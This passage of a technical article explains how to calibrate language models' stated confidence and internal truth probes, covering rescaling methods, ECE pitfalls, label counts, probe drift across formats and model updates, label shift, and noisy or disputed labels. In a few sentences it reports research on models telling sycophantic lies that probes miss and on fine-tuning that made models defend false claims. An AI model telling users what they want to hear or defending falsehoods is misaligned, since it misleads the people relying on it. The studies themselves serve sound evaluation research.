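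*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose four groups of equal size were right 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the time. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the new probabilities are 20%, 45%, 45% and 80%. This method could fit all three rows of the table.

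*Histogram binning* makes even fewer assumptions. It divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency of right answers in its bin, just as we、earlier relabelled The Weather Channel's 20% as 5.5%.

In one experiment, Sarfati and colleagues did use labels to rescale the stated confidence, by isotonic regression. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a method meant to improve calibration, then tested it on harder competition problems. The rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better than any other measure they tried, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. Its advantage in this case was therefore in ranking, which rescaling the stated confidence could not have improved.

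### Why rescaling leaves the ranking alone

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing for any T above zero, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Platt scaling is too, if its slope a is positive. Both rescalings therefore keep the answers in the same order by score. AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change.

Such a rescaling doesn't change which answers share a score, so the resolution stays the same and only the reliability penalty can shrink, as with the rain forecasts. Isotonic regression and binning can merge groups of answers, which may lower the resolution.

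Shen (2026) gives a proof and examples in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen asked eleven small models multiple-choice questions from two tests, had them state their confidence, and fitted each correction to that confidence on 200 questions per test. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 33.7% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.497. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.022. But the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.522, so the corrected numbers were close to a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy.

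On the other test, of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model was right only 22.4% of the time. Shen shows that if every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, temperature scaling must leave an ECE of at least 0.5 minus the accuracy, here 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling, which can shift confidences below 0.5, reduced it to 0.060.

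ECE can even rank a useful set of probabilities below a constant forecast of the base rate. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and a confidence estimator that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. The estimator separates right from wrong answers perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25, while a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of 0.

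They propose a different measure, EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), based on how a user would act on the probability. The user trusts an answer only if its probability is above a threshold τ, which is higher when a mistake would be more harmful. Trusting a right answer earns 1 − τ points and rejecting a wrong one earns τ points. EURO is the total divided by what a perfect judge would earn, and the overall score is its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the model is right half the time, a constant forecast of 0.5 earns a fraction 1 − τ of the perfect judge's total when τ is below 0.5, and a fraction τ when it is above. This averages to 0.75, so the interesting scores for such a model are between 0.75 and 1.

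Subramani and colleagues then trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a model's output was right. In one test, Qwen3-30B, a larger model, had to call software functions correctly. The model's own probabilities scored 0.510. Platt scaling raised that to 0.788 and reduced a smoothed version of ECE from 0.261 to 0.025. A classifier using a compressed form of the activations had the same calibration error but scored 0.865, so it was using information about correctness that the model's output probability did not contain. In a test on summarising scientific papers, however, the best activation-based classifier scored 0.785 and Platt scaling 0.781, so the activations added almost nothing.

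### How many labels are enough

Forecasting questions resolve slowly, so a newly deployed probe may have only a few hundred answers to check against. Suppose a bin contains n statements, each with a 0.8 chance of being true. The observed frequency of true statements has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). With 25 statements the standard error is 0.08, so a frequency of 0.72 or 0.88 would not be surprising, and ten bins of this size need 250 labels. Increasing the bin to 400 statements reduces the standard error to 0.02, but ten such bins need 4,000 labels.

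These errors don't cancel out in the ECE, because it takes the absolute value of each bin's gap. For a perfectly calibrated probe, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error. If its probabilities were spread evenly over ten bins with 25 labels each, its ECE would be about 0.06. With 400 labels in each bin, it would be about 0.016.

An ECE of 0.044 can mean different things depending on the number of labels. Sarfati and colleagues had 3,020, but the ten attempts at each question are not independent tests. A perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 if the attempts were independent and spread evenly over the bins, and nearly 0.06 if all ten attempts at a question always succeeded or failed together. Their probe's ECE lies between these two values, so the probe could be slightly miscalibrated or perfectly calibrated. The model's overconfidence is much more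 certain. In a related run, about 22% of its stated probabilities were above 0.9. Even if that share of the test set were only as informative as 66 independent labels, the standard error would be 0.06, far smaller than the gap between 0.93 and 0.70.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend a correction that meteorologists had developed. It subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of what chance alone would contribute, o(1 − o)/(n − 1), where o is the observed frequency in the bin and n is the number of labels in it. With 25 labels and a frequency of 0.8, this is 0.0067, equivalent to a gap of 0.08. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of labels required grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns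 that without such a correction, statistical tests reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, which is a normal result of removing the bias.

Bins also cause an error in the opposite direction. If a probe is too high for half the statements in a bin and too low for the other half, the errors can cancel out and make the bin look calibrated. Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier after Platt scaling, using 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more of the real error, so nobody can fully remove both problems with a fixed number of labels.

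Choosing a rescaling method involves a similar trade-off. Binning estimates a separate frequency in each bin, so with 250 labels split across ten bins, each new value near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.08. If the probe's numbers are all near 0.8 and are all wrong by the same amount, a one-parameter shift can estimate that amount from all 250 labels, which reduces the standard error to about 0.025. Kumar and colleagues show that, to reach a calibration error of ε, methods that fit a few parameters need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², while binning needs a number proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins. They also propose a hybrid that fits a smooth function first and then replaces its values with their average in each bin.

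With few labels, a formula with one or two parameters is therefore usually safer, provided that it is roughly the right shape. The table above shows what happens when it isn't. Isotonic regression can repair any distortion that preserves the order, but, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes, it is more prone to fitting noise in the sample. In Shen's experiments with 200 labels, it did about as well as Platt scaling on ECE. But it also reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one, which leaves fewer options for setting a threshold for trusting the model.

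Even a good correction may leave too little evidence for a high-stakes decision. Shen used the 200 labels to look for a confidence threshold above which a model's error rate would be below 20%, with 95% certainty. Shen found such a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, and for none when the limit was 10%.

Labels can sometimes be more useful for learning a new ranking than for rescaling existing scores. On the function-calling task, Subramani and colleagues found that most of their activation-based classifiers for Gemma-3-12B did better with 25 training labels than two rescaling methods did with 1,000. The model's output probability was a poor guide to correctness there, and rescaling it with more labels could not improve its ranking.

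### When hidden knowledge is a misplaced threshold

A probe often classifies statements more accurately than the model's own answers do. Some researchers took this as a sign that models represent the truth but output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this claim on two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared "queries", which use the probability the model gives to an answer, with linear probes trained on labelled questions and answers.

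The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5% against 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on a set of true and false factual claims. The probes were also much better calibrated on those two sets. Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration largely explained the probes' success. In many disagreements, the model's output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. If a model had encoded the right answer but output a wrong one, the probe should have been confidently right. Such cases were rare except on the factual claims, where the probes also made many errors.

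The comparison was uneven because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. This counts against the idea that only a probe can extract the information. However, they used only one wording for each test and expected a better one to change the pattern.

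Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a similar gap to a single number. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 0.500. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument the probe hadn't been trained on.

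This knowledge is less hidden than it looks, because it also shows in the model's output scores. Before a model picks a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could produce. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" and found that this margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200, so the model always answered "yes". On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations too high.

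They corrected this by subtracting one constant from every margin, which is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. They fitted the constant on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy depends on where the boundary lies, and it rose from 0.500 to 0.810 because the model now answered "no" when the margin was low. The ranking stayed the same, so AUROC did too.

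Setting the boundary at the median margin, so that half the answers became "no", gave the same accuracy of 0.810 without individual labels. This method only requires knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which the researchers knew because they had built the test. With natural questions, someone would have to estimate this share. A boundary fitted to one wording of the question also worked only partly for other wordings. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.83 when the two wordings raised the margins by similar amounts, and between 0.63 and 0.75 when those amounts differed by two standard deviations.

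A misplaced threshold doesn't explain all of the probe's advantage. The probe's accuracy was 0.898, and its AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the difference in AUROC shrank to 0.010 and 0.008, which is small but probably not zero. Some of the probe's success also came from cues unrelated to logic. It reached an AUROC of 0.817 without seeing the premises, presumably because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible. A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, and in some versions the larger models' margins ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which shifting the threshold can't fix. Still, before claiming that a probe has found hidden knowledge, researchers should compare it with the model's own output after a simple correction.

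### A right answer is not a record of belief

Sarfati and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the model's overconfidence in its forecasts is mainly a failure to report its internal confidence, and that the probe recovers this confidence. The calibration results alone don't establish this, because a probe trained on these truth labels could give the same numbers even if the model sincerely believed its answers to degree 0.93.

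Further evidence suggests that the probe may respond more to the difficulty of the question than to belief in a particular answer. Probes that read only the text before the model began reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question share this text, so such a probe gives them the same number even when their answers differ, whereas a degree of belief in an answer should depend on the answer. The news articles also provide a strong cue, since the model was right at least 86% of the time when they contained the correct answer and at most 33% of the time when they did not.

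Sarfati and colleagues found evidence for their interpretation in a related probe, which follows changes in the model's forecasts. They removed real articles from the prompts or inserted misleading ones, then compared the change in the probe's output with the change in the model's stated confidence. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast without detectably changing the written reasoning, and the directions still agreed in 79% of them. This connects the probe to something that affects the model's behaviour. But agreement in direction doesn't determine the scale, so it can't show whether the model's degree of belief was 0.93 or 0.70.

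A label for one answer is also a noisy measure of how well the model can answer the question. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of its attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of a single response, which is 0 or 1, from this expected accuracy of 0.7. A probe that gives 0.7 matches the expected accuracy but still has an average Brier score of 0.21 against single responses. Yang and colleagues prove that the average score against single responses always exceeds the score against expected accuracy by the variance of the outcomes. Sampling many answers to each question removes the noise, but this improves the measure of the model's success rate, not of its belief.

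Possible measures of the forecasting model's degree of belief can differ widely. Its average stated confidence was about 50%. How often it repeated its most common answer to a question fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers increased the randomness with which it chose its words. Its stated confidence hardly changed, and its accuracy stayed near 37% over most of that range. We can calculate accuracy from the truth labels, but we can't use them to tell which of the other figures, if any, measures what the model believed.

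Probes trained on different labels can find quite different directions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. They also changed Mistral-7B's activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence, which raised its average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 23% to 99%. The model evidently uses that direction when it states a confidence, but its stated confidence may differ from its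 actual confidence.

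## Carrying a calibrated probe to statements nobody has checked

The usual way to cope with missing labels is to calibrate a probe on statements people can check and then use it on statements they can't. A researcher might calibrate on capital cities and simple sums, for example, and then apply the probe to a chemical claim that no laboratory has tested. This works only if a score means the same thing in both places. For every score p, we need

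P(true | score p, checked statements) = P(true | score p, unchecked statements).

Nobody can test this equation directly, because the right-hand side requires the missing labels. But researchers can take statements with known labels, change the format, the wording or the model, and measure how the scores change. In several of these tests, the statements kept their ranking but their scores changed.

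### A truth probe in a chat format

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether a model playing Darwin or Aristotle represents the character's false beliefs as true. They trained logistic probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, presented as plain text. The role-play used a chat format, which surrounds each statement with formatting markers and often puts instructions before it, so they first tested the probes in that format on other statements whose truth was known. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 when the format did not change.

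The ranking survived, but the offset, a constant added to every sum z inside the probe, shifted. Suppose the chat format lowers every z by 2. The old calibration then no longer applies, because a statement that scored 0.88 as plain text now scores 0.5, and one that scored 0.5 now scores 0.12.

Sturgeon and colleagues therefore reported gaps between groups of statements rather than absolute values. If the format adds the same constant c to two sums, c cancels when one is subtracted from the other: (z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂. For each of 15 characters, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Under role-play, the gap favoured the believed falsehoods for all 15 characters, whether the researchers set up the character with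 a prompt or by fine-tuning the model on answers written in character.

The researchers also rescaled each probe so that known false statements averaged 0 and known true ones averaged 1, which let them compare models. On Llama, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, and the model defended them in 14% of cases when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. The largest shift came from training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play mostly changes what a model says and leaves its representation of truth nearly intact.

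A position on this scale is not a probability. The believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 after the in-character fine-tuning, although all are false. This average also doesn't show that the model half believed them, because the fine-tuning added only 0.05 and they must have averaged about 0.38 before it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to something other than truth in falsehoods that sound plausible.

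In layers 24 to 30 of Llama, the plain-text probe ranked statements no better than chance in the chat format, and the researchers needed labelled statements in that format to discover this. Such labels are easy to get, because putting "Paris is in France" into a chat doesn't change whether it is true. A researcher can run the same checked statements through the new format and recalibrate. This corrects for the change of format, but the researcher still doesn't know whether the calibration holds for statements nobody has checked.

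### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar subjects

Statements nobody has checked may also look different from the familiar facts used for calibration. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's representation of truth changes as text becomes less familiar. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words of a text poorly.

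On simple, unaltered statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and the true-or-false answers of Llama 3.1 8B all had AUROCs of at least 0.96. All three AUROCs fell as the statements' perplexity rose. Larger models were not more robust. The non-linear probe's AUROC fell fastest on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and hardly at all on the much smaller Gemma-3 4B. Some of the alterations are artificial, and typos can make a statement hard for anyone to read. But translation is a more natural change, and it lowered the AUROC considerably while hardly affecting perplexity.

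Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements, so the decline does not come from using an old probe on new text. The information itself had become harder to find, and rescaling the scores can't restore it. A calibrated probe would have to give probabilities closer to the base rate on unfamiliar text. A scale fitted on familiar text doesn't adjust for this, so its scores would probably be overconfident. This is an inference, because the experiment measured only ranking.

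New non-linear probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they did the original statements, which suggests that when older probes fail on negations, the fault is in the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The problem went away in the middle layers.

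Number comparisons show a similar reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, including one trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another. On "smaller than" sentences, that probe's accuracy was 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on the 70B model. A classifier that used only the words, without a language model, got 0%. A probe that has learned only to detect whether the first number is larger will be wrong about every "smaller than" sentence, and the 13B probe came close to that. If such a probe gives a "smaller than" sentence a score of 0.9, that is strong evidence that the sentence is false.

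Moving from familiar facts to obscure ones is a less drastic change. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained non-linear probes to detect whether three small models had answered trivia questions correctly. They balanced the training data so that the probes could not rely on features such as answer length. The AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions and 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about little-known subjects. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the models often asked for clarification on the third dataset and the automatic marking counted this as a wrong answer. Still, that dataset is probably the closest of the three to statements nobody has checked.

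Probes can also fail on the kinds of lies people want them to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

### A frozen probe on a retrained model

Companies update their models often, and a probe calibrated on one version may be used on the next. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured how such a probe drifts. They fitted probes to Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents describing an AI with an odd habit, such as promoting itself, and applied the original probes to the fine-tuned models without refitting.

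When the prompt contained no special instructions, the average AUROC on the factual statements across four such habits fell from 0.978 to 0.899 for Qwen and from 0.982 to 0.939 for Llama. The lowest AUROC for a Qwen model was 0.835. When the researchers instead trained the version of Qwen from before its chat training and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the AUROC fell only to 0.949.

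Nutter and colleagues note that fine-tuning might shift the probes' calibration, and they offer these results as a check, but AUROCs can't rule out such a shift. Another of their experiments, which used the same frozen probes on statements about whether something exists, suggests that the scale did change. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen probe gave an average of 76% to real things, such as penicillin, and 45% to made-up ones, such as "Orrenhaus Labs". Afterwards the averages were 60% and 50%, and the gap had narrowed from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points.

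The probe's score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The probe could have drifted, or the model could have become less sure what is real. The researchers also asked the models whether each thing was real and measured the probability of each answer. In a sample of 125 names, the average probability that Qwen gave to "real" stayed at about 91% for real things but rose from 6% to 60% for made-up ones. Real and made-up things became harder to tell apart by both methods, but most of the change in the probe's scores came from real things, while nearly all of the change in the model's answers came from made-up ones. If the answers reflect what the model believes, the drop in the probe's score for real things is an error.

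Correcting only the offset would not have been enough here, because both averages moved towards 50%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also had to correct both the shift and the spread of the scores after a model update. Sometimes the probe's direction becomes outdated too. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, the truth direction after training on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the old one. They fitted new probes to every fine-tuned model. As with a change of format, labels for plain facts remain valid after an update, so anyone with access to the new model can fit a new probe.

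### When only the share of true statements changes

A probe can be recalibrated for one kind of change without new labels for individual statements. Researchers often train probes on sets in which half the statements are true, but may then use them where true statements are rare. If this share is the only difference, true statements have the same distribution of scores in both sets, and so do false statements. Statisticians call this kind of change "label shift".

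Let π be the share of true statements in the old set and s a score. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a statement with that score is true:

P(true | s) / P(false | s) = [P(s | true) / P(s | false)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how common the score is among true and false statements, and by assumption it is the same in both sets. Only the second bracket changes. If π′ is the new share, then

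new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

If a probe is calibrated on a set where 50% of statements are true and then used on one where 10% are, its scores need correcting. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4:1 in the first set. The overall odds that a statement is true fall from 1:1 in the first set to 1:9 in the second, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. This gives a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 0.31.

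Counting statements gives the same answer. Suppose the old set had 500 true and 500 false statements, and 40 true and 10 false ones scored 0.8. A new set of 1,000 has 100 true statements, a fifth as many, and 900 false ones, 1.8 times as many. We should expect 8 true and 18 false statements at that score, and 8/26 is 0.31. The same correction changes a score of 0.5 to 0.1, 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.99 to 0.92. It is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1 and a shift of −2.2, the logarithm of 1/9.

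This correction calibrates the probe to how often statements are true rather than to how strongly the model believes them. The model may believe a statement equally strongly in both sets, yet the calibrated number is 0.8 in one and 0.31 in the other, because it depends on the other statements in the set.

### Estimating the share from unlabelled scores

This formula requires the new share, which is also unknown if nobody has checked the statements. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the scores with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method. The method starts by assuming that the share has not changed. It corrects every score using the current estimate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.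 Under the assumption of label shift, each round makes the observed scores more probable, until their probability reaches a maximum.

For example, a probe might give only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and be calibrated on a set that is half true. In that set, 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones score 0.8. If we apply the probe to 1,000 statements nobody has checked, 100 of which are true, it gives 0.8 to 80 true and 180 false statements, or 260 in all, and 0.2 to the other 740. The average score, 0.36, is the first new estimate of the share of true statements. Correcting the scores for a share of 0.36 lowers their average to 0.27, the next round gives 0.22, and the estimates settle at the correct share, 0.10.

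Real classifiers give less exact results. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested them on sets where the classes were not equally common. When one class's true share was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and when it was 90%, the estimate was 85.6%. Correcting a score of 0.8 with the 14.7% estimate would give 0.41, while using the true share of 10% would give 0.31. The correction still raised accuracy at a 10% share from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached using the true share. On medical records of diabetes, where they had set the share at 20%, the estimate was 24.8% and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

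The method needs good calibration to begin with. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is guaranteed to find the true share only if the classifier is completely calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling is not enough, because it can leave the average prediction too high or too low even on data like those used for fitting. A version that removes this bias works better. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the bias-corrected version followed by EM gave the lowest calibration error in 13 of 14 combinations of system and dataset. In one case it reduced the error from 0.271 without any correction to 0.035. Most of the improvement, however, came from fixing miscalibration that existed before the share changed.

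A worse problem arises when more than the share has changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge answers and state a probability that each is correct. Stated probabilities are not probe scores, but carrying a calibration from one subject to another raises the same difficulty for both. When the researchers changed only the share of correct answers, EM reduced the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true share would have reduced it to 0.173.

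They then carried calibrations between eight real domains, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. In 49% of the 448 transfers, the EM correction gave a worse Brier score than the original probabilities. This was a difficult test, because EM had only 16 unlabelled scores from each new domain, but temperature scaling with labels for those same 16 answers did harm in only 9% of transfers. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) also found that EM did not help when it carried a detector of AI misbehaviour between benchmarks, while thresholds fitted on a handful of labels were usable. It is therefore better to check even a few of the new statements where possible, but some statements can't be checked.

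### The same scores with different truths

The small example also shows why EM fails. Suppose the 1,000 new statements are half true, like the old set, but in a chat format that lowers many of the scores. Now 230 true and 30 false statements score 0.8. That again makes 260, so the unlabelled scores are identical to those in the first example.

| What changed | True among the 260 scored 0.8 | True among the 740 scored 0.2 |
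|---|---|---|
| Share of true statements fell to 10% | 80 (31%) | 20 (3%) |
| Scores fell, share still 50% | 230 (88%) | 270 (36%) |

In both cases, EM estimates a share of 10% and changes 0.8 to 0.31. This is right in the first case but badly wrong in the second, where the uncorrected 0.8 was much closer. Saerens and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether the share has changed, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. With this many statements, the test would indicate a change in the share in both cases.

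Afrin and Shihab prove that without some assumption about how truth relates to the scores, no procedure can guarantee calibration from labelled old data and unlabelled new data, however large the unlabelled sample. In their proof, the procedure cannot tell the new statements apart, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are true. The data are the same in both cases, so the procedure must give the same probability, which is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

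Even without labels, a shift in the scores can reveal that something has changed. The probe in the example gave 0.8 to half of the old statements but to only 26% of the new ones, so anyone comparing the two sets would notice the difference. However, calibration can also fail when the distribution of scores stays the same. Afrin and Shihab describe a probability estimate that is perfectly calibrated on the old data, where it is 0.25 for half the cases and 0.75 for the other half. In the new data, the scores have the same distribution, but the cases scored 0.25 are true 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are true only 25% of the time. Every score is now wrong by 0.5, and this can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

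## Labels that people dispute

The labels so far have mostly recorded plain facts, such as whether it rained or whether Paris is in France. But a label is someone's record of the answer to a question. The record may be mistaken or out of date, competent people may disagree about the answer, or the question may have no right answer.

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of questions that invite misconceptions, has examples of these problems. One item asks in which countries people work more hours than Mexicans. The accepted answer mentions that Cambodians might, but next year's statistics could change that. Another item marks the belief that the CIA killed John F. Kennedy as wrong. There is a fact about who killed him, but people still argue about it. A third asks "Are you conscious?" and marks "Yes, I am conscious" as wrong. Nobody knows how to check that label, and some philosophers doubt that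 such questions always have a definite answer.

### When one label in ten is wrong

Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated, but the people who labelled the statements made random mistakes, and each label has a chance ε of being the wrong way round. A statement scored p can carry the label "true" because it is true and the label is right, or because it is false and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

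observed frequency = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is 0.1 and a calibrated probe gives 100 statements a score of 0.9, about 90 of them are true. About 81 of the true statements and one of the ten false ones will be labelled "true", so the labelled fraction is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the probe looks overconfident by 0.08. Similarly, the fraction is 0.18 for a score of 0.1, but it stays at 0.5 for a score of 0.5. Rescaling the probe to fit these labels therefore pulls its scores towards 0.5. More labels of the same quality would reduce the random error in this correction but not the bias.

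Solving the equation for p recovers the right frequency, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9, but this requires knowing the error rate. Someone who thought it was 5% would get 0.86, and someone who thought it was 15% would get 0.96. Errors may also be mostly in one direction. For example, a tornado that nobody sees goes into the records as no tornado. If spotters missed 30% of tornadoes and never reported one that didn't happen, calibrated forecasts of 0.9 would appear to come true only 63% of the time.

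Meteorologists have worked for years on the problem of checking forecasts against observations that contain errors. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, says that they mostly ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly", and that this is acceptable if forecast errors are much larger. Ignoring them becomes harder to justify as forecasts improve. Bowler (2008), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification of MOGREPS*, found that observation errors made a British short-range system's forecasts look only about as skilful as its forecasts for a day further ahead really were. The effect was typically largest at short range, where the forecasts were best. Label errors also have a larger effect on a probe that is confident and accurate. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, claims that are true 99% of the time are labelled true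 about 89% of the time, while for claims that are true 55% of the time the figure only falls to 54%.

Faulty labels can also give the worse forecaster the better score. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. In the example above, the correct output of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.154 against the faulty labels, while an output of 0.82 has a better score, 0.148. This is a mild form of the problem with the "human simulator", which had a lower training loss because it copied people's mistakes.

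Ferro's remedy is to change the score so that, averaged over the possible errors in the label, it equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, write the condition as

s(f, x) = E[s′(f, Y) | X = x]

where s is the ordinary score, s′ the corrected one, x the truth and Y the recorded observation. For a yes-or-no label, this gives two equations with two unknowns. A forecast of 0.9 normally scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. With ε = 0.1, the corrected scores are −0.09 for the label "true" and 0.91 for the label "false". If the statement really is true, the average is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, as it should be. As Bessac and Naveau note, the correction works only if the distribution of the errors is known.

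Softening the labels, so that "true" counts as 0.9 and "false" as 0.1, applies the labeling error a second time instead of removing it. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, tested a version of this method and found that it made forecasts look less reliable than they were. The probe example shows how this can happen. Among the statements scored 0.9, 82% carry the label "true", so the average softened label is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, which is further from 0.9 than the unsoftened average of 0.82.

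The labels' error rate has to be estimated from other information. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with tornado spotting and pilots' reports of ice on their aircraft, relies on expert opinion or a smaller set of "gold standard" data. Pocernich's *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment* uses data from research aircraft as the gold standard for the pilots' reports. For a probe, specialists could recheck a sample of the labels, but this helps only if the specialists agree.

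### When careful readers disagree

Careful readers often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. ChaosNLI, a dataset of such questions, concentrates on hard cases. Its makers chose pairs of sentences on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new answers for each pair. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses the dataset to show the problems with reducing these answers to a majority label.

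Suppose 70 of 100 readers call each statement in a group true, and a probe gives each one 0.7. The majority label is always "true", so the probe looks underconfident by 0.3, and rescaling it to fit those labels would raise its output to 1. Fitting to majority labels therefore moves a probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, whereas random label errors move them towards 0.5.

Baan and colleagues imagined an ideal predictor that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of readers who chose it. Its most probable answer is always the majority one, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because the readers disagree. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, an older language model that they had trained on the task.

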